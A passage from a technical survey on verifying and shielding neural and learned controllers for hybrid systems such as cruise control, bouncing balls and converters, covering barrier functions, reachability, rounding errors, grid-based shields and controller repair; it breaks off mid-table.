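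The braking invariant is correct but fails the third condition. The rate of change of its natural barrier function, v² − 2Bp, is exactly zero under full braking, and the condition requires it to be negative. Differential dynamic logic can prove such borderline cases, but they cause problems when a computer carries out the commands.

Engineers can also train a second network to serve as φ, but they must then verify that network. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) identifies this check as the main bottleneck, which gets worse as the network and the number of state variables grow. Its method uses linear bounds of the kind CROWN computes and handles larger networks than earlier solvers based on exact logic. According to *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on drug delivery, a barrier function can also act as a filter during operation,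 solving a small optimisation problem at every time step to keep the command safe.

### Reachable sets that stop growing

The competition's tools could also prove safety for all time if the sets of states they compute stopped growing. If the set after some control period lies entirely within the sets already computed, further periods cannot add new states, so all the sets together form an invariant. ReachECO, a tool for repairing controllers, uses such fixed points.

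For the network −3x, the proof depends on how precise the bounds are. The linear bounds calculated earlier, [−0.85, 0.85] after one period of 0.1 seconds, lie inside the initial set [−1, 1], so computing one period is enough to prove safety for all time. The separate intervals start at [−1.3, 1.3] and keep growing, so they do not prove safety.

Teuber and colleagues tried this approach on cruise control, using NNV to check whether any run could leave the braking invariant. NNV's sets have flat sides, so they can only approximate the invariant's curved boundary. If the starting set is slightly too large, it includes states in the losing set, and the proof fails for every controller. If it is slightly too small, it leaves out the states closest to the boundary, where a wrong command does the most harm. With one choice of settings, NNV wrongly verified the original network, which is known to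 crash.

In a second test, Teuber and colleagues gave several tools 0.009 per cent of the state space. NNV needed 711 seconds to prove safety for a tenth of a second, while JuliaReach, CORA and POLAR proved nothing. NCubeV took 124 seconds to verify the retrained network over the whole range, apart from the tiny gaps mentioned above. The comparison is somewhat biased towards NCubeV, because Teuber and colleagues chose the other tools' settings themselves, those tools have improved since, and the 124 seconds exclude the human work of finding and proving the envelope.

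### When a computer rounds the numbers

The 2024 guarantee treats the network as a function over real numbers with unlimited precision, but a computer rounds at almost every operation. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) shows that tiny errors can make the guarantee fail even when the proof is correct.

The simplest example is a robot that can only move towards a wall. At distance p from the wall, it may choose any speed v ≥ 0 with Tv ≤ p, where T is the time until its next decision, so it cannot hit the wall before then. This is safe in exact real arithmetic. But once the robot reaches the wall, the only permitted speed is zero, and any upward rounding error causes a collision. Letting the robot reverse helps, but braking earlier does not, because repeated errors can still move it forward.

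The cruise control envelope from 2024 has the same weakness. At 10 metres and a closing speed of 10 m/s, only braking at the full 5 m/s² prevents a collision. If the brakes deliver 4.99 m/s², the car needs 10.02 metres.

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert look for such weaknesses by treating control as a game in which the controller chooses an action and an opponent then changes it by up to a fixed amount δ. An envelope is robust if the controller always has a permitted action that stays safe whatever the opponent does. The network must choose such an action in every state of the invariant. The cruise control envelope failed this test, so they wrote a new one that does not rely on exact full braking and proved it in KeYmaera X.

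NCubeV could then check the networks with the error included:

| Network | Time over real numbers | Time with errors up to δ |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration | 2.0 min | 9.3 min |
| Cruise control, choice of three accelerations | 59 s | 1 min |
| Aircraft, after "do not climb" | 18.9 min | 27.5 min |
| Aircraft, after "do not descend" | 15.8 min | 19.1 min |

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert conclude that the errors add no significant overhead. This conclusion fits three of the rows better than the first row, where the time more than quadrupled.

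When a network chooses from a list of actions, even the smallest rounding error can change its choice near the border between two actions. The proof therefore has to show that both actions are safe there.

In the last step, a program called Daisy generates code in fixed-point arithmetic, which stores each number with a set number of binary digits, and guarantees that the rounding error stays below δ. For a simple formula that steers the robot, a tolerance of 0.25 reduced the numbers from 32 bits to at most 17 and the running time from 68 clock cycles to 30. For each neural network, Daisy took one and a half to two hours, saved only 2 to 6 per cent of the bits and hardly changed the running time. The tolerance δ must also cover any inaccuracy in the brakes or other actuators, so an engineer should allow only part of it for rounding.

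### Who finds the invariant?

School physics gives the invariant for cruise control, but not for most machines. The theorem-proving category of ARCH-COMP gives an idea of how much help provers need. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report: Hybrid Systems Theorem Proving*, Mitsch, Jin and colleagues (2026) report KeYmaera X's results at three levels of assistance. In "scripted" mode, an expert writes out significant parts of the proof. In "hints" mode, the model comes with known properties such as invariants. In automatic mode, the prover gets only the model and the specification.

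| Problems | Number | Scripted | Hints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small hybrid designs | 61 | 60 | 49 | 50 |
| Nonlinear equations without jumps | 141 | 101 | 56 | 85 |
| Games against an opponent | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Case studies | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

On the nonlinear equations, automatic proofs rose from 59 in 2025 to 85. Proofs with hints fell from 96 to 56 because the prover no longer falls back on full automation when the user's own instructions fail. The case studies, which include train control and collision avoidance, are the closest to real applications, and five of the eight were proved automatically in both years. No problem in the category has a neural controller, so these results concern only the envelope half of the work.

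For a water tank, the manual part included writing a separate invariant for each of the valve's three modes, because no single invariant worked for the flow in all of them. Depending on the mode, the level rises by 10, falls by 8 or falls by 10 per unit of time, and it must stay between 190 and 1,100. While the valve is open, for instance, the level is at most 1,090 plus 10 times the time since the last control step. With these invariants, the prover HHLPy generated more than 690 proof obligations and proved them all automatically.

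Language models may take over some of this work. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, connected GPT-5 to KeYmaera X. The model proposes proof steps and KeYmaera X checks each one, so a mistake by the model can waste time but cannot produce a false proof. The model then summarises what went wrong before it tries again. This combination proved all five case studies, none of which KeYmaera X could prove automatically. One of them, a reactor cooling system, had taken a human expert three days. When the model received its full history of attempts instead of a summary, it proved only two.

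Taheri and colleagues tested language models on barrier certificates. BarrierBench contains 100 systems with one to eight variables, and 68 of them also need a controller. In the baseline test, a model gets a single prompt. In the full setup, it gets a similar solved problem, tests its proposal on 5,000 sample points, submits it to a solver for a formal check, and revises it if the check fails.

| Model | Single prompt | Full system |
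|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 | 90 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 17 | 46 |

Both models are more than a year old, so newer ones may do better. The ten systems that Claude Sonnet 4 failed on have complicated dynamics, and some mix trigonometric and exponential terms. The solvers often timed out on such systems too.

Some of the solved problems are very easy. In one, each step brings the state a hundred times closer to the origin. The squared distance from the origin is at most 0.4625 at the start and at least 0.5625 in the unsafe region, so the circle where the certificate x₁² + x₂² − 0.5 equals zero separates the initial states from the unsafe ones. The controllers in BarrierBench are also short formulas. A neural controller would put hundreds of ReLUs into f, and the solver would have to handle all of them.

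### What the model leaves out

Neither the unlimited-time proof nor the 5-second proof implies the other, because they assume different behavior from the car ahead. In the two-variable model used for the unlimited-time proof, that car never brakes, while in the competition's 5-second instance it brakes at 2 m/s² from the start.

The two models also differ in how they represent braking. Teuber and colleagues let the acceleration change instantly, while the competition's cars respond with a delay. Ignoring drag, a car with that delay needs 14.4 metres to lose a closing speed of 10 m/s with a braking command of 5, compared with 10 metres without the delay. The set p ≥ v²/(2B) is therefore not an invariant of the competition's plant. The NCubeV experiments also use a braking limit of B = 100. If the unit is metres per second squared, that is about ten times the acceleration of gravity, far more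 than a road car's brakes can deliver.

The guarantee is also limited in space, because NCubeV checked only gaps of up to 100 and the theorem covers runs only while they stay in the checked range. If the car falls further behind, the network receives unverified inputs.

Mitsch suggests monitoring these assumptions during operation. ModelPlex can generate a monitor that compares the measured behaviour with the model and switches to a fallback controller when they differ, and the formulas used to check the network can serve as a shield. But a monitor may detect the difference too late. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, 5 metres apart, which the invariant permits because the closing speed is zero. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in about 56 metres. The car behind needs 90 metres to stop at 5 m/s², so it hits the car ahead even if both start braking at the same instant.

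## How are shields tested on hybrid systems?

A shield restricts or replaces a controller's actions to keep the system safe. Unlike repair, it leaves the controller unchanged. To test a shield, researchers model the plant, compute the shield from the model, and simulate an agent acting under the shield, where an agent is any controller that picks actions from a list. The best test plants so far for hybrid systems come from the 2023 experiments of Brorholt and colleagues, because several of those plants jump or switch.

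### A game on a grid

Brorholt and colleagues treat control as a game between the controller and its environment. The environment stands for everything the controller doesn't decide, such as random losses of speed. They divide the plant's possible states into a grid of equal cells. In each round, the controller picks an action, and then the environment picks the next cell. It can pick any cell that the plant could reach by the next decision from some state in the current cell. The controller loses if the plant ever enters a cell that contains an unsafe state.

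The cells from which the controller can win for ever are the largest set S that satisfies

S = S₀ ∩ {C : under some action, every cell that C can reach lies in S},

where S₀ is the set of cells that contain only safe states. The word "largest" is needed because the empty set satisfies the equation too. An algorithm finds S by starting with S₀ and removing every cell that has no suitable action. Each removal can leave other cells without one, so it repeats the check until nothing changes. On a finite grid this always ends.

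For example, suppose a car is driving towards a wall. It is 1 to 6 cells away, at a speed of 0 to 3 cells per step. The controller can brake or accelerate, which lowers or raises the speed by one within those limits. The car then moves as many cells as its new speed, or one more if it slips on the wet road. It cannot slip if its new speed is zero. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Start with all 24 combinations of distance and speed.
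2. At speed 2, braking still moves the car one or two cells, so it may crash from distances 1 and 2. At speed 3, braking moves it two or three cells, so it may crash from distances 1 to 3. Remove these five combinations.
3. At speed 3 and distance 4 or 5, braking may now lead to distance 1 or 2 at speed 2, which step 2 removed. Remove these two combinations as well.
4. Another check removes nothing, so 17 combinations remain.

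The shield allows an action if all its possible results are among the 17:

| Speed | Distance 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | brake | brake | either | either | either | either |
| 1 | brake | brake | brake | brake | brake | either |
| 2 | lost | lost | brake | brake | brake | brake |
| 3 | lost | lost | lost | lost | lost | brake |

At distance 5 and speed 3, the car cannot crash in the next step if it brakes. But if it slips twice in a row, it hits the wall in the step after that, and no choice of actions can rule this out.

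This is the most permissive shield for the grid, because it forbids an action only if that action could lead to a lost cell. Brorholt and colleagues prove that a winning strategy on the grid also keeps the original, continuous system safe at every decision, provided the list of possible moves between cells is complete.

### The five test plants

| Plant | Controller's choice | Safety requirement | Secondary aim |
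|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | hit or don't hit | the ball never comes to rest | few hits |
| Random walk | fast or slow step | cross the line before time runs out | low cost |
| Cruise control | accelerate, hold speed or brake | no collision | stay close to the car in front |
| DC-DC converter | store or release energy | output within 0.5 volts of 15 | few switches, small error |
| Oil pump | on or off | volume between two limits | low volume |

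The player in the ball model decides every 0.1 seconds whether to hit the ball. A hit works only if the ball is at least 4 metres up. A ball rising at speed v leaves the hit with a downward speed between 4 + 0.9v and 4 + v metres per second, while a ball falling at less than 4 metres per second speeds up to 4. The ball is dead when it is within a centimetre of the floor and moving at no more than 1 metre per second. During training, the penalty is 1 for each hit and 1,000 for a dead ball. An agent trained without a shield needed about 48 hits in 120 seconds, but its strategy was unsafe despite the large penalty for a dead ball.

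The cruise control model is more demanding than the one in the neural network competition, where the lead car brakes in one fixed way. Here both cars can accelerate or brake freely, and can also reverse. If the controlled car is standing still and the lead car is reversing towards it at high speed, the shield forces the controlled car to reverse too.

The converter and the oil pump are both industrial cases. The converter raises 10 volts to 15 by alternately storing energy in an inductor and releasing it. In the pump case, oil consumption jumps between constant levels in a pattern that repeats every 20 seconds, with random variation. Once the pump stops, it must stay off for two seconds, so the shield has to make sure the oil will last that long before it allows a stop.

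### Estimating the moves by simulation

Listing all possible moves between cells requires solving a reachability problem for every cell and action, and for many hybrid plants no general method exists. Brorholt and colleagues therefore estimate the list by simulation. They choose n evenly spaced values of each variable in a cell, which gives n² starting states for a plant with two variables. They then simulate each starting state for one control period and record the cells in which the runs end. For random effects, they sample the random value as an extra variable or use the worst case, such as the ball's greatest loss of speed.

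The simulations can miss a move. If no simulation of the car above included a slip, the algorithm would count distance 2 at speed 2 as safe, along with distances 4 and 5 at speed 3, and a real slip could cause a crash. Because a missing move can only make the shield more permissive, the method cannot give a hard guarantee of safety.

In a test with 100 million random states of the ball, three values per variable were enough for the estimated list to contain the actual move more than 99 per cent of the time. This sounds reassuring, but a 120-second run involves 1,200 decisions. What matters is whether the missing moves lead to lost cells, and Brorholt and colleagues tested this by running complete shields. They also computed a shield with JuliaReach, whose over-approximations cannot miss a move:

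| Cell width | Method | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 values per variable | 2 min | unsafe run found |
| 0.02 | 4 values | 2 min | no unsafe run found |
| 0.01 | 4 values | 19 min | no unsafe run found |
| 0.01 | 16 values | 57 min | no unsafe run found |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24.5 hours | no safe strategy from the start |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 hours | safe by construction |

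JuliaReach took 41 hours on the finer grid because it had to check 3.6 million cells with two actions each, at about 0.02 seconds per combination. The ball's equations are linear, which makes them relatively easy for JuliaReach. The two 0.01 shields largely agree, though JuliaReach's is slightly stricter.

To test the sampled shields, Brorholt and colleagues let an agent choose at random among the actions each shield allowed, for a million episodes. If no episode is unsafe, the upper 99 per cent confidence limit for the probability of an unsafe episode is about 5.3 in a million. This matches the interval they report for the probability of a safe episode in cruise control, the converter and the oil pump, which is 99.9995 to 100 per cent. For the ball they report a lower limit of 99.9999 per cent, which would take more than five million episodes. A year contains about 263,000 two-minute episodes,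 so a rate of 5.3 in a million would still mean an average of 1.4 dead balls a year.

The random agent may also be too easy a test. Brorholt and colleagues chose it because a trained agent may have learned to avoid danger and so would not challenge the shield much. But a random agent hits the ball more often than necessary, which keeps it moving fast. An agent trained to use few hits has a reason to wait until the last moment the shield permits, when an error in the shield would matter most.

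### Why more samples can remove the strategy

On the coarsest grid for the converter, with cells 0.05 wide, the method found a shield in 41 seconds using two values per variable, and no violations occurred in a million episodes. But with three or four values, it found that no safe strategy existed from the initial state.

For example, suppose each of the car's cells now covers two distances: 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6. If the algorithm samples only the larger distance in each cell, it tests the cell 5–6 at speed 3 from distance 6, where the car can brake to distance 4 or 3. Both are in the cell 3–4, which is safe at speed 2, so the algorithm declares the starting cell safe. If it also samples distance 5, it finds that a slip leads to distance 2 at speed 2, which is lost. It then marks the whole cell 5–6 as lost at speed 3, although a car at distance 6 can always stop in time.

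Extra samples add moves for the environment, so the set of safe cells can only shrink. The coarse grid overestimates the danger because it treats all the states in a cell alike, and the moves missing from the smaller samples had masked this. The "no safe strategy" result therefore comes from the coarse grid and does not show that the converter is uncontrollable. With cells 0.02 or 0.01 wide, the method found a shield whether it sampled two, three or four values per variable. An engineer should refine the grid while adding samples, and trust the result only once it stops changing.

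Shields take longer to compute on finer grids. Halving the cell width for cruise control raised the number of cells from 190,000 to 1.5 million. The longest computation for the oil pump took 5 hours and 23 minutes, compared with 36 minutes for cruise control.

### Shielding during training or afterwards

A pre-shield is active while the agent learns, so the agent chooses only among safe actions. A post-shield is added after training and overrides unsafe choices. Brorholt and colleagues compared both with unshielded agents that received a penalty of 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 for each safety violation during training. They trained each kind of agent ten times and evaluated every agent on 1,000 runs.

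Unshielded agents with low penalties had the lowest running costs but violated the safety requirements. Higher penalties reduced the violations but did not reliably prevent them. Agents with a pre-shield generally performed better than those with a post-shield.

For cruise control, Brorholt and colleagues also tried to improve the post-shield. When it overrides an action, several safe replacements may be available, and the simplest rule is to pick one at random. These are the results for an agent trained for 12,000 episodes with a penalty of 10:

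| Shield and choice of replacement | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Post-shield, random | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| Post-shield, fewest interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| Post-shield, lowest cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| Post-shield, agent's own preference | 11,493 | 14.55 |
| Pre-shield | 6,912 | not applicable |

The random post-shield has a 65 per cent higher cost than the pre-shield, and choosing better replacement actions recovers little of the difference. This is probably because the post-shielded agent learned a plan that depends on forbidden actions. When the shield overrides one, the agent is safe for the moment but continues with a plan that no longer fits. The pre-shielded agent learned the best plan it could find using only permitted actions.

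Pre-shielding requires access to the training process. An engineer who buys a finished controller can only add a post-shield.

### What carries over to neural controllers

Brorholt and colleagues do not describe any of their agents as neural networks. The agents come from Uppaal Stratego, a tool that combines reinforcement learning with the analysis of timed and hybrid models. They choose actions by Q-values, which estimate the future cost of each action.

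The shield would work unchanged with a neural network. Computing it requires only the plant, the actions and the control period, so a larger network is no harder to shield. This is a major advantage over the verification tools, which have to follow sets of states through every layer.

Three conditions limit this advantage. First, the shield needs the plant's state as input, whereas the racing car's controller received only laser readings. Second, the method needs a finite list of actions. VerticalCAS has one, but the competition's cruise control network can output any acceleration, so its commands would have to be rounded to a few permitted values. Third, the grid must be small enough to compute. Dividing each of the quadrotor's 12 variables into ten intervals would give 10¹² cells, and taking three values per variable would give 531,441 starting states in each cell.

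The cost figures may not apply to neural networks at all. A network could adapt to a shield better or worse than Stratego's agents did, and only an experiment can show which.

### Uppaal Coshy makes shields smaller

The 2023 method required someone to write the sampling by hand for each model. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) automates it for models written in Uppaal and also allows decisions at irregular intervals. In one version of the ball model, the time between decisions varies randomly from 0.05 to 0.1 seconds.

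Automation made the handling of randomness less thorough. Coshy cannot identify every source of randomness in a model, so it draws random values from their distributions and repeats each simulation m times instead of covering the extremes systematically. If an outcome has a 1 per cent chance of occurring in each simulation, then with nine starting states per cell and m = 20, the tool misses it with probability 0.99¹⁸⁰, or about 16 per cent.

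Users also have to decide whether leaving the grid counts as safe. The ball has no obvious maximum speed, so a very fast one may leave the grid. If the user declares this safe, the shield allows hits at any speed. Otherwise, it forbids hitting a ball that is already fast.

Coshy's other main contribution is compression. Neighbouring cells often allow the same actions, so an algorithm called CAAP merges them into larger rectangles, which another program arranges as a decision tree. The merged shield allows exactly the same actions as the original:

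| Plant | Time to compute shield | Cells | Time to merge | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 218 s | 1,430,000 | 53 s | 2,972 |
| DC-DC converter | 1,430 s | 136,800 | 21 s | 571 |
| Random walk | 82 s | 40,000 | 1.5 s | 60 |
| Water tank | 0.1 s | 168 | 0.1 s | 24 |

None of these shields allowed a violation in 10,000 runs. The paper gives a lower confidence limit of 99.47 per cent, but 10,000 runs without a violation give a limit of 99.947 per cent, so a digit seems to be missing.

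Choosing better variables can save even more cells and time. A ball's energy stays constant while it is in the air, but its height keeps changing. When Brorholt and colleagues used energy and velocity for the grid instead of height and velocity, Coshy needed only 1,300 cells and 5 seconds, and CAAP reduced the result to 79 regions.

They also trained two agents for the ball. One had no shield and no penalty for a dead ball. It never hit the ball, so all of its 10,000 runs were unsafe. The other learned under the shield and averaged 34.6 hits in 120 seconds, with no violations in 10,000 runs. This agent was trained to use fewer hits, so its result partly addresses the concern about random players.

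### Shields from proofs

A control envelope proved in differential dynamic logic can also serve as a shield, and it doesn't need a grid. Such shields have to be designed for the worst case of anything unknown, which is a weakness. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method that loosens the shield's restrictions as the agent measures its surroundings.

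The main example is a train that must stop before a given point on a track of unknown slope. Suppose the train travels at 20 metres per second and its brakes can slow it by 1 metre per second squared. If the steepest possible descent halves this deceleration, the train needs 20²/(2 × 0.5) = 400 metres to stop.

Suppose measurements show that the descent here reduces the train's braking rate by at most 0.1, and that this reduction can change by at most 0.0005 per metre of track. Over the next 400 metres, the reduction can rise to at most 0.3. The train can then count on a braking rate of 0.7 and needs only 286 metres to stop, so the shield can let it accelerate for longer.

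The proof keeps the bound on the slope as a symbol, so it remains valid when the bound's value changes. But the measurements are noisy, so any bound based on them may be wrong. Feng and colleagues therefore give the shield a safety budget, which is the total probability of failure the user accepts, and each new bound uses up part of it. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a bound may fail with probability 10⁻⁸, a bound based on a single measurement must allow for an error of 0.56, while one based on the average of 25 measurements must allow for only 0.11.

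The agent must choose which measurements to combine without seeing their values, and it may use each only once. Otherwise it could pick the readings that happen to permit the fastest driving. Under these rules, Feng and colleagues prove that a run of any length stays safe with at least the chosen probability.

The method was tested on four tasks: a train that repeatedly crosses a hill, a train on varying tracks, a robot that has a lamp and must find a bridge at night, and an aircraft that must work out whether an intruder follows collision avoidance rules. The table gives the average reward after training (higher is better) and the unshielded agents' average number of crashes during training.

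| Task | No shield | Adaptive shield | Fixed shield | Crashes without shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Irregular tracks, little noise | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Regular tracks, more noise | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| Bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

Agents with either shield never crashed during or after training. The adaptive shield recovered about half of the reward that the fixed shield lost on the hill, and almost all of it for the aircraft. In the bridge task, the robot could not learn to cross under the fixed shield, because that shield could not use the information from the lamp.

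The absence of crashes is good evidence that the software works as intended, but it is weak evidence about real trains because the simulated plants satisfied the assumptions of the proof. The method suits neural controllers better than a grid in one respect, because it can check a continuous command directly, but it requires an expert to find the envelope.

### Switching to a backup controller

A Simplex architecture has two complete controllers. The primary one may be a neural network, and a simpler backup takes over when a monitor predicts danger. The backup stays in control until the system has recovered, whereas a post-shield may correct just one action.

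In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) design backup controllers that must return the system to its preferred region by a deadline. They measure the deviation from the target state with V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a matrix. The states with V(x) ≤ c form an ellipsoid. If V shrinks at every control step and the ellipsoid fits inside the safety limits, the ellipsoid is an invariant. An optimiser searches for the controller with the largest such ellipsoid.

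The deadline determines how fast V must shrink. Suppose a deviation has to fall from 0.5 to 0.14 within 2.5 seconds, with a command every 0.1 seconds. This gives 25 steps, and Adhikary and Dey's formula requires V to shrink at each step by a fraction of at least

1 − (0.14/0.5)^(2/25) = 0.097.

However, their proof of the deadline is incomplete because it omits a constant that depends on the ellipsoid's shape. V can shrink on schedule while the state moves from the ellipsoid's short axis to its long one, but the state's distance from the target then shrinks more slowly. If the long axis is ten times the short one, recovery at the minimum rate could take 70 steps instead of 25. The argument that the state stays inside the ellipsoid does not depend on this constant.

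Adhikary and Dey tested the method in simulation on the pitch of an aircraft and on an inverted pendulum. For each plant, they computed several backups with different control periods, so that a busy processor can use a slower one:

| Plant | Deadline | Usable control periods |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft pitch | 1 s | five, from 20 to 120 ms |
| Aircraft pitch | 2.5 s | nine, from 20 to 300 ms |
| Inverted pendulum | 1 s | none |
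| Inverted pendulum | 2 s | three, from 20 to 60 ms |
| Inverted pendulum | 2.5 s | eight, from 20 to 240 ms |

The optimiser found controllers for the pendulum's one-second deadline, but their ellipsoids were too small to be useful. The simulated runs shown for the 2.5-second deadline all recovered in time. Computing a backup took about 0.43 seconds, compared with about 0.85 for a method based on quadratic programming.

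These tests provide little evidence about switching plants, because each plant follows one linear equation near a fixed operating point and the jumps come only from changes of controller. Adhikary and Dey also do not describe a neural network as the primary controller in either test.

### Limits on acceleration and jerk

Some requirements concern how a state changes as well as its value. Sudden braking can hurt a passenger even if the car hits nothing. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) extends the game on a grid to limits on speed, acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

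They calculate these quantities from successive positions. Suppose a car was at position 5 one step ago and is now at 8, so its speed is 3. If its speed can change by at most 1 per step, it must move at least 2 cells in the next step and 1 in the step after, so it cannot stop before position 11. If there is a wall at 11, the car cannot avoid hitting it. A car parked at position 8 would be safe, but a shield that knows only the current position cannot tell the two cases apart.

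The game therefore has to be played on histories of positions. Speed depends on two positions, acceleration on three and jerk on four. Cano and colleagues show that the shield can store one position fewer than the calculation uses, because the last position is the one the next action leads to. They also prove that storing less than this is not enough. On a road with 100 positions, a shield against jerk so has to cover a million full-length histories, instead of the 100 million it would cover if it stored all four positions.

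The algorithm saves further work by solving the limits in order. A history that already breaks the speed limit is unsafe whatever its acceleration, so the algorithm can discard it before checking acceleration. In the reported experiments, both changes substantially reduced the computation needed to produce a shield. The running example is a car between two walls, with a disturbance that shifts its position at each step.

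### What a shield benchmark should measure

A benchmark should count violations with more than one kind of agent and state the number and length of the runs. A random agent tests ordinary use, and a trained agent tests the situations its goal leads it to seek. The falsification tools could act as a third kind of agent by searching for sequences of actions that the shield permits but that lead to a violation.

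The benchmark must also detect violations between decisions. The 2023 definition of a safe run covers only the states at which the controller acts, so a voltage could leave its limits and return within one period without counting as a violation. The model can include a mode that the system enters at any violation and cannot leave, so that the violation still shows at the next decision.

Interventions need a precise definition. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, count an intervention whenever the shield's output differs from the controller's proposal. They call it necessary if the proposed action could have taken the system out of the region where the shield can guarantee safety. Under this definition, a coarse grid can make an intervention "necessary" even though the plant was in no danger, so a benchmark should compare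 the shield with one computed on a finer grid. A pre-shielded agent has no interventions to count, so a useful substitute would be the share of decisions at which the shield leaves only one action.

Test results must report lost performance alongside safety violations, because a shield could prevent every violation by never letting a train leave the station. The number of interventions is a poor measure of lost performance. In the cruise control experiment, the post-shield that intervened most had the lowest cost of the four. The fairest comparison includes an unshielded agent, a pre-shielded one and a post-shielded one, all with the same amount of training.

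Synthesis time should include failed attempts with other grids and any hours an expert spends on a proof. Synthesis time can also matter during operation. Corsi and colleagues consider a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves and needs a new shield whenever it finds one. They compute one shield per possible obstacle in advance, which takes a few minutes. During operation, they combine the relevant shields by keeping only the actions that all of them allow and then removing states left without a safe action. Each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, and was up to five times faster than computing a shield from scratch. A few seconds may still be too long for a fast robot, so a benchmark should report the slowest update as well as the average.

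A shield must fit in the memory of the small computer inside a machine. Merging neighbouring cells can reduce the memory needed, so the shield's size after compression is more informative than its number of cells. Tests should also report the time the shield takes per decision. Feng and colleagues report that their shields added at most 15 per cent to the running time during training, but a controller that acts every few milliseconds needs a limit on how long the slowest single decision can take.

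## Can a controller that fails verification be repaired?

When a controller fails verification, engineers can sometimes repair it by changing it until a tool can prove it safe. Finding which commands to change is the hard part, because the command that makes a crash unavoidable may come long before the crash.

Suppose a car is 15 metres behind another, closing at 10 metres per second, and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Its controller issues a command every 0.1 seconds and holds the speed until the cars collide after 1.5 seconds. Changing only the last command, at 1.4 seconds, to full braking would lower the impact speed from 10 to about 9.5 metres per second. To avoid contact, the car has to start braking by 0.4 seconds, ten commands earlier, when the gap is 11 metres.

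Retraining a controller to remove one failure can create another, because the weights it changes affect the output in many states. A cycle of finding failures and retraining may therefore never end.

### How ReachECO finds the command to change

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, which uses the failed proof to find where to intervene. ReachECO requires a controller that divides the state space into a finite number of cells and gives the same command throughout each cell, which removes the need to over-approximate the network. Kresse and colleagues use differentiable weightless controllers, which consist mainly of small lookup tables. Engineers can train them by gradient descent, like ordinary neural networks, and then convert them to digital circuits without approximation. The cruise control version divides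 gap and relative speed into 82 intervals each, for 6,724 cells in total.

In a small example of the procedure, a car drives toward a wall. At each step it either brakes, which lowers its speed by 1, or accelerates, which raises its speed by 1 up to a maximum of 3. It then moves as many squares as its new speed. The controller accelerates if the wall is more than 3 squares away and brakes otherwise. The car starts 9 squares from the wall at speed 2.

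1. **Forward reachability.** ReachECO follows the car to distance 6 at speed 3, distance 3 at speed 3, and distance 1 at speed 2. In the next step, the car hits the wall.
2. **Failing boxes.** ReachECO marks distance 1 at speed 2 as failing.
3. **Search for a safe continuation.** Both commands hit the wall from there, so ReachECO adds this state to the part of the losing set it knows.
4. **Backtracking.** One step earlier, at distance 3 and speed 3, ReachECO looks for two safe steps. Accelerating hits the wall, and braking leads to the state it has just marked as lost. Another step back, at distance 6 and speed 3, it needs three safe steps and finds them by braking each time.
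5. **Joint assignment.** ReachECO assigns one command to every cell. Two cells change from "accelerate" to "brake": distance 6 at speed 3, and distance 4 at speed 2.
6. **Another forward pass.** The car now stops at distance 3 and stays there. The set of states has stopped growing, so the proof holds for unlimited time.

In a real plant, ReachECO works with boxes of states, and a box can spread over several cells in one step. Continuing safely then requires a suitable command for every resulting box.

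Two failures may also require different commands in the same cell. For example, a cell in front of an obstacle may contain some states from which a robot has to turn left and others from which it has to turn right. ReachECO passes all the requirements to a constraint solver, which looks for one command per cell and tries to stay close to the original controller. If no choice of commands meets all the requirements, ReachECO backtracks further, so that the robot can turn before it reaches the cell. If the conflict remains at the initial states, ReachECO returns the verdict "unknown".

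The repair is a circuit that runs alongside the original one. It checks whether the state lies in a repaired cell and, if so, looks up a stored correction and adds it to the output. In all other cells, the controller behaves as before.

### What the theorems assume

The soundness theorem guarantees that any controller ReachECO returns is safe up to the time horizon, or indefinitely if the computed sets of reachable states have stopped growing. It assumes that these sets contain every state the plant can reach, including between commands, and that ReachECO rechecks every step a change could affect. In tasks with a goal, the guarantee ends when the system reaches the goal.

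Termination requires finitely many cells, commands, time steps and initial boxes, and a solver that finds a joint assignment whenever one exists. The proof works because each new requirement rules out the current controller and only finitely many controllers exist. But with 11 alternative commands per cell, the cruise control grid allows up to 12⁶⁷²⁴ controllers, a number with more than 7,000 digits, so the theorem gives no useful limit on the running time.

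According to the completeness theorem, ReachECO finds a repair if some controller on the same cells would pass the same check. The theorem requires an exhaustive search over all commands, which Kresse and colleagues call "largely aspirational". A weaker version allows a restricted search if the search always includes the commands of some controller that would pass. Both versions depend on the precision of the computed sets, so an unknown verdict does not prove that a controller is beyond repair.

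### Cruise control

Kresse and colleagues trained five circuits as controllers for Teuber and colleagues' two-variable cruise control model, whose losing set has a simple formula. Before repair, each circuit crashed in 12 to 33 per cent of its 1,000 simulated runs. ReachECO repaired all five and certified them as safe for unlimited time. Their average reward also rose from 2,434 to 3,861, largely because each crash had carried a 2,000-point penalty.

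The repair time depended on what ReachECO knew about the losing set. These are the averages for initial gaps of up to 30 metres:

| Information available to ReachECO | Verification and repair |
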